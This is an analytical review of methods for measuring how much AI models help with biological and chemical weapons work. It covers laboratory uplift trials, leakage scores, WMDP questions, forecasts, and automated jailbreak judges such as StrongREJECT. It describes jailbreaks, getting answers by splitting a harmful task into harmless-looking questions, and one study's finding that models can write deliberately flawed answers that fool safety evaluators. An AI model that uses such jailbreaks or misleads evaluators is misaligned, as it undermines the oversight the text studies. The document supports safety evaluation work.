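Participants in laboratory trials may try less hard than an attacker would. Hong and colleagues paid people by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, and forbade them to study the tasks outside the sessions. An attacker would presumably put in extra hours. Whether this difference lowers the measured uplift is less clear, since more effort would help people in both groups. People with only the internet might catch up by searching longer, or those with a model might learn to get much more out of it.

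Lack of practice with models is more likely to reduce the measured gain. After four hours of training, participants' use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (short pieces of text) over the trial. Forty per cent never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment is one of the more useful things to show a model. The true share may be lower, because the researchers could count images sent to OpenAI's and Google's models but not to Anthropic's.

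Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at keeping cells alive, which might suggest that practice wouldn't have helped. That inference is weak because nobody randomly assigned how much people used the models. People whose cells keep dying have more reason to ask for help, and this could hide a real benefit. A third arm with several weeks of training in using the models for laboratory work would be a much better test.

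It is also possible that text is a poor way to teach bench work. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, and those without models increasingly believed they were missing out.

Some features of the trial could exaggerate uplift. Both groups could read online forums but could not post questions, send email or message anyone. The model group could still ask the model for help. Outside the trial, a novice without a model could ask a knowledgeable stranger, so the internet group's baseline may have been artificially low. Removing the safety classifiers could also exaggerate uplift if the aim is to estimate the effect of models as companies release them.

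The models tested in a trial soon become outdated. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, notes in a post for METR that four new leading models appeared while it was running. Participants gained access to GPT-5 with only about two weeks left, and the results came out six months after the last session. By June 2026 Anthropic had released Mythos 5, which it believes can save even experts substantial time on work relevant to known weapons. The trial didn't measure how novices would do with a model like that. Righetti proposes running such trials about every six months, alongside quicker tests of each new model. He also thinks it is still unknown whether, overall, the trials overstate or understate what models would contribute outside the laboratory.

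### Novices or experts

No public trial has measured how much models help trained biologists with lab work. Some critics of the novice trials consider that more important than measuring help to novices. Experts can make better use of a model's answers, so they should benefit from a better model before novices do. If a developer waits to act until novices succeed in a trial, people with partial expertise may already have had dangerous help for years. Past attackers were often trained. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees working on its weapons, and US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a senior researcher at an army biodefence laboratory.

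One answer is that there are far more novices than experts. If a country has 1,500 people without relevant training for every biologist with a doctorate, and people in both groups are equally likely to want to cause mass harm, then an expert must be 1,500 times as likely as a novice to succeed for the groups to pose the same total risk. But a ratio that large is plausible if a novice's chance is close to zero. The novice trials so far are consistent with a near-zero chance, at least for an entire weapons project, although they can't establish it.

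Righetti gives a better reason to test novices: the trial established how well they do without models. Specialists had disagreed about this, and many had expected far more people to finish. If a future trial finds that models add, say, 15 percentage points, researchers will be able to judge what that means because they know the starting point. Novices are also easier to recruit in large numbers and to compare with one another, whereas one "expert" may have three years of experience and another twenty, in different specialities.

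The evidence is mixed on whether experts or novices gain more from a model. In OpenAI's trial, access to GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, but one of them cautioned that people may fail to notice a model's errors outside their own field. Anthropic reports the opposite pattern for Mythos 5 in chemistry, where users who already knew more got more from the model.

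These observations are compatible if models are most useful to people who have general scientific training but lack a particular speciality. Such people can judge most of what they read and still have something to learn. If so, they would be a better choice for the next laboratory trial than complete beginners or leading specialists.

A crossover design would suit trials with experts. Each participant would attempt one task with the internet alone and another of similar difficulty with the internet and a model, in random order. Comparing people with themselves removes most of the problem of unequal experience, so the trial could be smaller. The tasks would have to be similar enough to compare but different enough that solving the first doesn't teach the second, and researchers would need to check this in advance with people who use no model. Righetti also expects expert trials to be substantially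 harder than the novice one because teams of experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and research closer to real weapons needs stricter oversight.

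## Do likelihood scores and multiple-choice tests predict task success?

A laboratory trial takes months, and a single agent run can take more than a day. Computing the probability that a language model assigns to the right answer takes seconds, and a multiple-choice test takes minutes. If either result reliably predicted task success, testers could use it to check every new model and keep the trials for doubtful cases.

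### A leakage score built from likelihoods

Glukhov and colleagues measure leakage with a small language model as the solver and a multiple-choice question as the task. The solver gives the right option a probability p_before on its own, and p_after once it has read the answers collected from another model. In information theory, a solver that gives the right option probability p still lacks −ln p units of information about it. Reading the answers therefore supplies

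−ln(p_before) − (−ln(p_after)) = ln(p_after / p_before)

units. The unit is the nat, worth about 1.44 of the bits that measure expert help.

This log ratio reflects only the factor by which the probability grew. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, so both give 2.20 nats, although a solver at 0.9 has practically learned the answer and a solver at 0.009 still knows almost nothing. Glukhov and colleagues correct for this by multiplying by the final probability:

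leakage score = p_after × ln(p_after / p_before)

The rise to 0.9 now scores 1.98 and the rise to 0.009 scores 0.02.

| What happens to the solver | p_before | p_after | Log ratio | Leakage score | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the answer | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 | +80 points |
| Stays almost ignorant | 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 | +0.8 points |
| Stops guessing among four options | 0.25 | 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 | +75 points |
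| Gives up a confident error | 0.01 | 1 | 4.61 | 4.61 | +99 points |
| Becomes fairly sure of the answer | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.82 | +50 points |
| Loses confidence in the answer | 0.75 | 0.25 | −1.10 | −0.27 | −50 points |

The score still depends heavily on the solver's initial beliefs. Suppose one baker thinks four possible faults are equally likely, then learns that the oven runs cool. Learning this scores 1.39. Another baker was almost sure that the baking powder was stale and gave the oven a probability of only 0.01. For this baker, learning about the oven scores 4.61, more than three times as much, although both bakers end up knowing the same thing.

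Rewarding the correction makes some sense, since a baker who is sure of the wrong fault may never look at the oven. But the extra reward is far larger than the extra benefit. If each baker repairs whichever fault seems most likely, the answers raise the guesser's chance of success by 75 percentage points and the mistaken baker's by at most 100. The score also changes with differences that hardly matter in practice. If the mistaken baker had initially given the right fault a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the score would be 6.91.

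Glukhov and colleagues left out questions on which the solver was already nearly certain of one option, right or wrong. This removes the most confident errors, but a solver can still split most of its probability among three wrong options and give the right one a probability of 0.01.

Another problem with averages is that the score counts gains more heavily than losses. If a set of answers raises the solver's probability of the correct answer from 0.25 to 0.75 on half the questions and lowers it from 0.75 to 0.25 on the other half, the solver is no better informed overall, yet its average score is 0.27. Any text that changes the solver's beliefs without improving them will tend to get a positive score. Glukhov and colleagues chose this asymmetry deliberately, because a developer has no reason to worry if an attacker becomes confident of a wrong answer. That makes sense for setting safety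 limits, but an attacker who acts on wrong answers will fail more often, so a forecast of success has to count the losses too. Testers could measure how much of a score comes from changes that don't improve the solver's beliefs by running the same questions with an irrelevant text of equal length.

A plain difference in probability avoids all these problems, as the last column of the table shows. It is close to zero for the trivial rise to 0.009, almost the same for the two bakers, and zero on average when gains and losses cancel out. The logarithm is useful to Glukhov and colleagues because it lets them apply theorems from information theory, including the one behind their upper bound on the leakage from a whole set of answers. Testers who only want to forecast success don't need those theorems and could report the difference instead.

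### What an average score means

The questions came from WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Glukhov and colleagues used the 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that their safety filter flagged. Llama 3.1 70B, the larger model, supplied the information. In biology, leakage averaged 0.95 when Mistral 7B was the solver and 0.59 when Llama 3.1 8B was. In chemistry, the averages were 0.48 and 0.38. All four averages were higher than with a method that tried to get the flagged question answered directly, and three of the differences were statistically significant.

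An average score of 0.95 is hard to interpret in practical terms. The solver's probability for the right answer might have risen from 0.25 to about 0.81 on every question, so that it would now choose the right option on nearly all of them. Or it might have risen from 0.01 to 1 on a fifth of the questions and stayed the same on the rest. Reporting accuracy before and after, along with the score, would distinguish these cases.

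Glukhov and colleagues did not check whether higher leakage scores go with more success at anything beyond answering multiple-choice questions. Brown and colleagues built on their work but counted correct answers instead, so their results don't validate the score either. This would be fairly easy to check in cybersecurity. Testers could write a few questions about each subtask, calculate the leakage score for several dozen sets of answers, and see whether agents complete more subtasks when given the highest-scoring sets. Until someone shows such a relationship, a high leakage score is a reason to test further, but a low score offers little reassurance.

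### From likelihood to choice

Likelihoods do have the advantage of changing more smoothly than multiple-choice scores. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, worked out where the smoothness disappears. They wanted to know why developers could predict how well a larger model would fit text in general, but not how well it would do on a particular benchmark. They tested five families of language models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated, for each question, how closely a model's score followed the amount of computation used to train it.

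A multiple-choice score comes from a likelihood in three steps:

1. Convert the log likelihood of the right answer into a probability. At this point the right answer competes with every other text the model could produce.
2. Keep only the listed options and rescale their probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. Mark the question right if the right option has the highest probability, and wrong otherwise.

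On a benchmark of science questions, log likelihoods correlated with training computation at above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions. Converting the log likelihoods to probabilities did not change the ranking of the models. After the rescaling, only 40 per cent of questions had a correlation that high, and marking answers right or wrong reduced the share further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

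Most of the predictability is therefore lost before answers are marked right or wrong, because the result also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer, "oven", a probability of 0.02 and the wrong answer, "flour", a probability of 0.01, with the rest spread over thousands of other words. A larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.06. The probability of "oven" has doubled, but its share between the two options has fallen from 67 to 40 per cent, so the larger model chooses "flour". To predict the choice, we would also have to know how the probability of each wrong option changes. A finer-grained score doesn't help much. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which measures how far the probabilities are from the ideal of 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, and it followed training computation no better than the rescaled probabilities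 did.

Raw likelihoods track training computation closely, but this predictability doesn't make them the better choice for leakage tests, because a solver acts on what it believes most. A baker who now thinks the oven is twice as likely to be at fault as before, but suspects the flour even more, will change the flour. Raw likelihood is smooth partly because it ignores the competing beliefs that determine what the solver does. Glukhov and colleagues' score reflects some of these beliefs, since their solver chooses among listed options, but it misses wrong ideas that nobody listed.

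The models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested are now old and had at most 13 billion parameters. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits a formula that predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training budget, using models trained on 48 different budgets. It warns that the trend on a benchmark depends heavily on which questions the benchmark contains, because different questions become solvable at different points. Even a perfect formula of this kind would forecast only a test score, and someone would still have to show that the score predicts task success.

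### When the options give the answer away

A solver may also choose the right option without knowing the answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) shows that models can often answer questions from popular benchmarks without seeing the question. The right option may be longer or more precise than the others, or the only one of its kind. For example, if the baker's four options were a cool oven, a cracked bowl, a blunt knife and an old apron, a solver could pick the oven without knowing anything about sponge cake.

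A solver that answers correctly from the options alone may be using a shortcut, which is a flaw in the item, or may know enough to work out the question and answer it properly. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes a way to separate the two cases. Three language models see only the options, choose one and guess the question, and another model judges whether the guess matches the real question. If the models choose correctly but guess a different question, the item counts as having a shortcut.

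WMDP has many such items. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which tested whether removing hazardous texts from training data keeps a model ignorant of their contents, found that models did substantially better on the WMDP biology questions that had shortcuts than on the others. A model that knew nothing about the subject could therefore have looked knowledgeable on the original set. Removing the shortcut questions left 868 that measure more reliably what models know.

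Shortcuts in the options, like the shortcuts that agents find, mostly raise the baseline and make the measured gain too small. They can also inflate the gain if the answers give the solver just enough background to rule out the three wrong options. Ruling out wrong causes helps much less when there is no list to choose from.

Questions without options avoid both errors. In answer matching, the solver writes its own answer and another model checks whether it agrees with a reference answer. *Answer Matching* reports that these checks agree with human graders about as well as the graders agree with one another, while multiple-choice results agree poorly with the graders. Changing the format also changes the ranking of several models, so some models must be better at recognising answers than at producing them. Producing the answer is closer to what an attacker has to do. A multiple-choice set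 with an answer key is easy to convert if its questions make sense without their options.

An easier remedy is to ask the solver to mark every true statement in a list. Someone guessing at random has a 1 in 16 chance of getting a list of four statements entirely right, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance with a list of ten. But the solver still doesn't have to come up with the statements.

### Easy questions and hard ones

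A question set is also useless for comparing models if weak and strong models score about the same on it. Brown and colleagues tested this with ten models that rarely refuse. They combined the models' scores on biology questions from three benchmarks into a single measure of biological ability, then ranked the models by it. The rank correlation with this measure was only 0.11 for WMDP's biology questions, compared with 0.94 for their own harder set.

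With only ten models, a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. For 0.94, the range is roughly 0.75 to 0.99, so the harder set does seem clearly better. The low correlation is more surprising because WMDP was one of the three benchmarks behind the combined measure. It is probably low because WMDP's questions have become too easy. When most models get most of them right, the remaining differences reflect shortcuts and luck more than knowledge.

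The high figure may be somewhat inflated. If any of the models that Brown and colleagues used as filters were among the ten, the selection would have pushed the weak ones down the ranking and the strong ones up.

More importantly, the measure of ability in this comparison is a combination of test scores, so even a correlation of 0.94 shows only that the tests agree with one another. The low correlation is easier to interpret, because a test that correlates poorly with other biology tests is unlikely to predict success at something harder. It also weakens Glukhov and colleagues' results on leakage, since they took their questions from WMDP. Brown and colleagues add that strong models answer WMDP questions without refusing, so an attacker wouldn't need to assemble the answers from harmless-looking pieces.

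### From choosing to doing

Two studies of novices show that results on question sets and practical tasks can differ widely. Zhang and colleagues found that language models produced large gains on biology questions and computer-based tasks, while Hong and colleagues found no significant gain in laboratory work in the trial at Active Site.

Zhang and colleagues based their headline figure on two groups of people. Ten participants, with backgrounds such as English literature, psychology and film, answered the multiple-choice and written questions over two months. They alternated between working with models and working with the internet alone, so each person served as their own comparison. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and some programming experience did the longer computer-based tasks. Each worked under only one condition and usually did one task.

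Each of the ten participants alternated between working with and without a model, so differences in ability between people don't distort the comparison. The participants also answered about 200 questions, most of them with a limit of an hour and a half. But ten people can't represent novices in general, however many questions they answer. Alternating could also have made the gain from using a model look smaller, because something a participant learned from a model on one question might help on the next one without it. Hourly pay with no reward for right answers could have made the gain look larger, because participants could stop when they felt they were getting nowhere, and they probably reached that point sooner without a model.

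The gains were large on questions that look much like practical work. On a test of troubleshooting virology protocols, novices' average score rose from 0.051 with the internet alone to 0.277 with models. On a test about working with human pathogens, it rose from 0.104 to 0.413. On both tests, the novices with models outscored experts who used the internet without models, who scored 0.222 and 0.310. The comparison is unfair to the experts, though, because they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Results varied more on the computer-based tasks. On one, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778, and on another, nobody in either group scored any points.

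Across all their tasks, Zhang and colleagues estimate an odds ratio of 4.16, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. In Active Site's laboratory trial, four of the 77 novices with models finished the core sequence. About 17 would have finished if the odds ratio had been 4.16, and about 12 if it had been 2.63. The success rate in the internet group is uncertain because only five people there finished, but chance is unlikely to account for the whole gap between 17 and four. The odds ratio was no higher than about 1.8 on any of the trial's five tasks.

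It would be tempting to attribute the gap entirely to the difference between knowing and doing. But the studies differ in many other ways:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 for the question sets, mostly from the arts and social sciences; 47 with technical backgrounds for computer-based tasks | 153, half from biological fields |
| Assignment | Alternating conditions for the 10; one condition each for the 47 | Random, one condition each |
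| Experience with models | Some had evaluated models or written prompts before | Four hours of training for everyone |
| Safeguards | In place | Classifiers off |
| Starting point | A question written by specialists | A general objective |
| Time | Mostly 1.5 hours per question, up to 13 hours for the longest task | Up to 156 hours over eight weeks |
| Attempts | One final answer | Unlimited |
| Success | The right answer or a working program | A measured laboratory sample |

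Some of these differences can't explain the gap. Safeguards should have reduced the gain in Zhang and colleagues' study, yet that study found the larger gain. Participants in both studies could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the models were much the same. Both studies also left plenty of room for improvement, with baselines of about 5 per cent on the questions and 6.6 per cent for the core sequence.

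Who frames the question probably matters a great deal. A specialist who writes a troubleshooting question has already decided which observations are relevant and described them in the right terms. A novice can paste that question into a model and get a relevant reply. At the bench, the same novice sees a cloudy flask and has to work out what to mention. Hong and colleagues similarly say that benchmarks rely on questions written by experts, but that people often read the results as a guide to what novices could do.

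A novice answering a question can also just hand in the model's answer. About 80 per cent of Zhang and colleagues' participants with access to models asked them for direct answers at least once, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. The models alone often did even better, so much of the measured uplift was probably the models' own ability, passed on by participants. A novice can't do this in laboratory work, because they have to turn the model's reply into movements, timings and judgements about what healthy cells look like.

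Carrying out a task also requires knowing which answers to trust. Participants who said they were 100 per cent confident were right only about 45 per cent of the time with models and about 35 per cent without them. An overconfident mistake loses one point on a question set, but in a laboratory it can waste days of work and spoil everything that depends on it.

Knowledge may still have helped at the bench. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the group with models got that far. These aren't 21 independent pieces of evidence, because the same people appear at every step and those who start a task are more likely to reach its later stages. But the pattern fits the idea that models help people find a protocol and begin, which mostly requires information, and help less with carrying it through.

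Researchers could separate these explanations by giving both kinds of test to the same people. Before each laboratory task, every participant would answer questions about that task, with or without a model according to their group. If the model raised the question scores but not the success rate, the difficulty would be in carrying out the task. If it raised neither, the difficulty would be that novices can't get good answers from a model without a specialist to phrase the question. Hong and colleagues' trial already took eight weeks of each participant's time, so an hour of questions before each task would add very little.

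### What forecasters expected

Specialists who think about these risks for a living didn't anticipate the gap either. Before the results of the trial came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*

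| Median forecast for completing the core sequence | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists were furthest from the truth, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn. But most of their error was in the baseline. The virologists' two medians were 10 points apart and the superforecasters' were 8, so the two groups seem to have expected similar gains from the models. The differences between groups weren't statistically significant because each group had so few people.

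Parry and colleagues don't establish how much the respondents relied on benchmark results. Still, a forecast that models would roughly double the success rate is what one might expect from someone who had read that models outperform virologists on troubleshooting questions. This is only one trial, and its low completion rates also surprised its designers, so we can't judge from it how accurate such forecasts are in general. But it does suggest that experts can't yet reliably predict task success from test scores.

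Three months later, 65 of the respondents learned the results and answered again. In one question, they estimated the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or at least a trillion dollars in damage. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Twenty-six respondents lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Among the 15 who had forecast the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent.

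The respondents also estimated the outbreak risk if a repeat of the trial found a large effect. If 25 per cent of novices with models completed the core sequence, compared with 5 per cent of those without them, the median estimate would rise to 0.7 per cent. A fivefold gain in bench success would therefore roughly double their estimate of the risk, which is reasonable if bench skill is only one of several things an attacker needs.

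They don't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for novices with models was 7 per cent if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. Parry and colleagues point out that benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected in the near term. Repeating the trial would show whether success in the laboratory is also rising faster than forecast.

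## Do judges and rubrics predict task success?

Multiple-choice scoring doesn't work for a repair plan or a page of instructions, so testers use human or model judges to grade them. Model judges are popular because they are fast and cheap. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) could collect and grade more than 3,700 answers in 15 minutes for less than a dollar.

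A judge can tell from the text whether the model was willing to help, how much detail it gave and whether the detail sounds plausible. It is much harder to tell whether the instructions would work. Suppose two pages of advice on the sunken sponge are identical, except that one gives the right oven temperature and the other gives one 40 degrees too low, so the cake wouldn't rise. A judge who doesn't bake would give both pages the same mark, and they would also score the same on a rubric that only requires the advice to state a temperature.

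### From refusals to useful answers

Early automated judges often measured even less than this. Researchers used them to study jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards would normally make it refuse. Many studies counted a jailbreak as successful if the reply contained no refusal. But a model can comply with a request and still produce nonsense, so Souly and colleagues proposed the StrongREJECT score:

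score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A model judge sets "refused" to 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. It also rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. The formula uses these ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a rating of 1 becomes 0, a 3 becomes 0.5 and a 5 becomes 1. Some invented replies to the baker show how the score behaves:

| Reply | Specific | Convincing | Score |
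|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to discuss cakes | – | – | 0 |
| "Adjust your oven a little" | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Exact temperature, obviously absurd | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Exact temperature, plausible but wrong | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Exact temperature, correct | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two replies get the same mark unless the judge knows enough about baking to spot the error.

To test the StrongREJECT score, Souly and colleagues paid five people to label 1,361 answers and compared the median human label with the automated scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overestimated the human scores by 0.48 on average, and StrongREJECT overestimated them by 0.01. StrongREJECT's typical error was 0.08 across all answers but 0.20 across those that people considered at least partly harmful, so much of its accuracy came from recognising useless replies.

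A person with internet access could answer the benchmark's questions well within an hour. This makes the answers easy to check, but it also means a model could get a perfect score and provide almost no uplift over web search.

### Agreement with human readers

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers and found that StrongREJECT was still among the better ones. Five of the six used the same underlying language model, so the differences between those five came mostly from how they graded.

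JADES, which splits each request into weighted sub-questions and grades the reply to each one, agreed with the human labels most often. It matched them on 92.3 per cent of answers in the first set and 95.2 per cent in the second, compared with 89.5 and 93.0 per cent for StrongREJECT. The first set came from the developers of JADES, which might have favoured it, but JADES also led on the second, which came from the developers of a rival judge, so its lead is probably real.

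A judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark gives each answer a single overall verdict. It agreed with the labels on 85.5 per cent of the second set, but a judge that called every answer a failure would have agreed on 78 per cent, because only 73 of the 330 answers counted as successful jailbreaks.

Even a very good judge can raise mostly false alarms when real successes are rare. On the second set, JADES wrongly flagged 3.9 per cent of the failed answers as successes, and Mu's figures imply that it caught about 92 per cent of the successful ones. At those rates, on 1,000 answers with 20 successes, it would flag about 18 of the successes and 38 of the failures, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

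*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected answers that a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. The people agreed with 1,437 of the flags, or 22 per cent. Four other judges then graded a balanced selection of these answers and did little better than chance. For some kinds of request, the four judges nearly always agreed with one another but were usually wrong.

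This was a harsh test because every answer had already got past one judge, and judges tend to share weaknesses. But testers can easily create the same conditions by accident. If they try thousands of variations and keep whatever a judge flags, they will collect that judge's errors.

All these figures measure how well judges agree with people who read the answers, not how well they predict outcomes. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated whether the model intended to comply, so they could count code that wouldn't run or instructions that would fail as fully harmful. A judge could match such labels perfectly and still be useless for predicting task success.

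Expert labels are better, but they have the same limitation. In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label 700 answers. The experts agreed 93 per cent of the time, and a model judge agreed with one expert 97 per cent of the time and with the other 95 per cent. But two readers can easily agree because they both missed the same plausible error. Huang and colleagues caution that even experts have incomplete knowledge and that their labels shouldn't count as a perfect standard.

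Huang and colleagues also wrote a scoring guide for each question, with an average of 4.3 things that a useful answer must contain. This made the judge much less likely to give credit for irrelevant text. When a model had misunderstood the request, StrongREJECT wrongly gave credit in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent for the new method. But the judge checks whether the required content is present, so an answer with the right step but a wrong value could still get the point.

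*"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) found that many apparent jailbreak successes were hallucinations, and proposed checking separately whether an answer's facts are right and whether what it describes would work. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found that models can also deliberately write flawed answers that sound harmful, and that these answers misled every judge it tested, including StrongREJECT.

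### The jailbreak tax

Researchers can avoid judges altogether by using questions with known answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, took mathematics problems and multiple-choice biology questions and made models treat them as forbidden. They then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway, and checked how many were correct. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the model's original accuracy that disappears:

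tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

The second accuracy covers only the questions that the model answered, so a refusal doesn't count as an error.

The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92 per cent. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, but under one jailbreak, with a tax of 91 per cent, it solved only about 8 per cent. How often a jailbreak produced an answer had no clear relation to how accurate the answers were. Some methods got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99 per cent of the time, which a tester counting non-refusals would have recorded as almost complete success, but accuracy in that experiment fell by as much as 26 per cent.

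The results for biology probably understate how much knowledge the models failed to use. Each question had four options, so a model that guessed every time would still get about 25 per cent right. Since Llama's original accuracy was 79 per cent, guessing would produce a tax of 68 per cent, not 100.

Stronger models now seem to lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five multiple-choice biology benchmarks. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 per cent of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7 per cent when it could reason at maximum length. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such advantage for more capable models, but they compared three sizes of the older Llama 3.1.

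Zhu and colleagues may have slightly underestimated how much accuracy an attacker would lose. For each jailbreak and benchmark, they tried ten ways of prompting the model and reported the result from the most accurate one. An attacker without an answer key couldn't be sure which of the ten to trust.

The loss also depends on the task. It tended to be larger on questions that required more reasoning, and in a preliminary experiment with an agent it averaged 40 per cent, even for a version of Opus 4.6. If that result holds up, multiple-choice questions understate the loss on practical work. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable. This seems right, because the loss varies too much between models, methods and tasks for any standard discount to turn a judge's ratings into success rates.

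When people extract harmful information through harmless-looking questions, the model's answers may not lose any accuracy, since it is answering ordinary questions in ordinary language. The answers will still contain the model's usual errors, which a judge has to find.

### Planted mistakes and published procedures

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) checked whether two automatic graders could find such errors in answers about hazardous chemistry.

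One was a keyword rubric, which listed technical terms that appeared often in a strong model's answers and scored each answer based on how many it contained. The other was a model judge that compared each answer with several reference answers on each of the task's three or four subgoals. It then averaged the differences into a score from 0 to 8, where 4 meant the answer was as good as the references.

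| Check | Keyword rubric | Comparison judge |
|---|---|---|
| Planted mistakes that it caught | 10.5% | 50.9% |
| Agreement with experts on the better of two answers | 75% | 88% |
| Published procedures for harmless chemicals | About 40% of keywords | 4.6 out of 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to the same harmless tasks | 82% of keywords | 2.6 out of 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B's answers to the same harmless tasks | About 40% of keywords | 0.8 out of 8 |

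For the first check, a language model inserted realistic mistakes into good answers. The comparison judge caught nearly five times as many of them as the rubric did, but it still missed about half, which is a serious weakness when a single mistake can ruin the result.

For the second, experts on chemical weapons compared 120 pairs of answers. Choosing the longer answer matched their preference 72 per cent of the time. The rubric matched it on only about four more pairs, which could easily be luck. The comparison judge matched it 88 per cent of the time, which is a more convincing lead. Both graders may do worse on closely matched answers, since the pairs came from models of very different ability. The experts also judged the answers by reading them, so the comparison judge's agreement with them doesn't show that it predicts task success.

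The third check used expert-vetted procedures from a chemistry journal. The rubric rated them about the same as Llama's answers and far below Claude's, but the comparison judge ranked them first. The most likely explanation is that the rubric rewarded answers for resembling the model answers its keywords came from.

This kind of bias could make a model appear to provide uplift when it provides none. Suppose everyone in the control group copies a correct procedure from a journal, and everyone in the model group copies an answer from Claude. The rubric would give the control group about 40 per cent and the model group about 82 per cent, an apparent gain of about 42 points, even if the journal's procedures worked better. Trials in which experts score written plans could have the same problem if the rubric came from a model's answers.

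### Ratings compared with results

A few studies of harmless tasks have compared ratings with the results when a person or AI agent did the work. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026), agents analysed raw data from biological samples and had to reach a particular scientific conclusion, which a program checked. Four model judges also scored the agents' work, using rubrics about the most important decisions. The judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.93 with one another, but their mean score had a correlation of only 0.24 with success.

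The second figure understates how well the judges predicted success. Only about 6 per cent of the runs succeeded, and correlations with such a rare outcome tend to be low. Successful runs scored 72 per cent on average and failed ones 46 per cent. If half the runs had succeeded, with the same gap and the same spread of scores, the correlation would have been about 0.46. Comparing a randomly chosen successful run with a randomly chosen failed one is probably more informative. The successful run scores higher about 79 per cent of the time.

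Even among the tenth of runs that the judges rated highest, only 34 per cent had succeeded, so a high rating was not proof of success. The ratings would have been more useful for deciding which results to check. That top tenth contained a little over half of all the successes, so a tester who checked only those runs would have avoided most of the checking but missed nearly half of the successes.

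Small errors on individual rubric items can also add up. In *OpenComputer* (2026), people reviewed 120 runs of agents using ordinary software. A program that checked the software's final state matched the human verdict on 113 runs, and a model judge matched it on 95, or 79 per cent. On single checklist items, the judge agreed with people 92 per cent of the time. If errors were independent, the judge would agree with people on all the items of a three-item checklist about 78 per cent of the time.

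*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that even advanced models made many errors on detailed rubric items. Taking a majority vote among several judges helped, but the benefit shrank as the number of votes grew.

Judges seem to do best when the text they rate contains most of what determines success. *Lean4Agent* (2026) had GPT-5.5 rate the workflows that agents would follow. On tasks about understanding scientific papers, its ratings largely agreed with a formal check. On software tasks, where success depends more on what happens when the code runs, the ratings matched actual performance only weakly.

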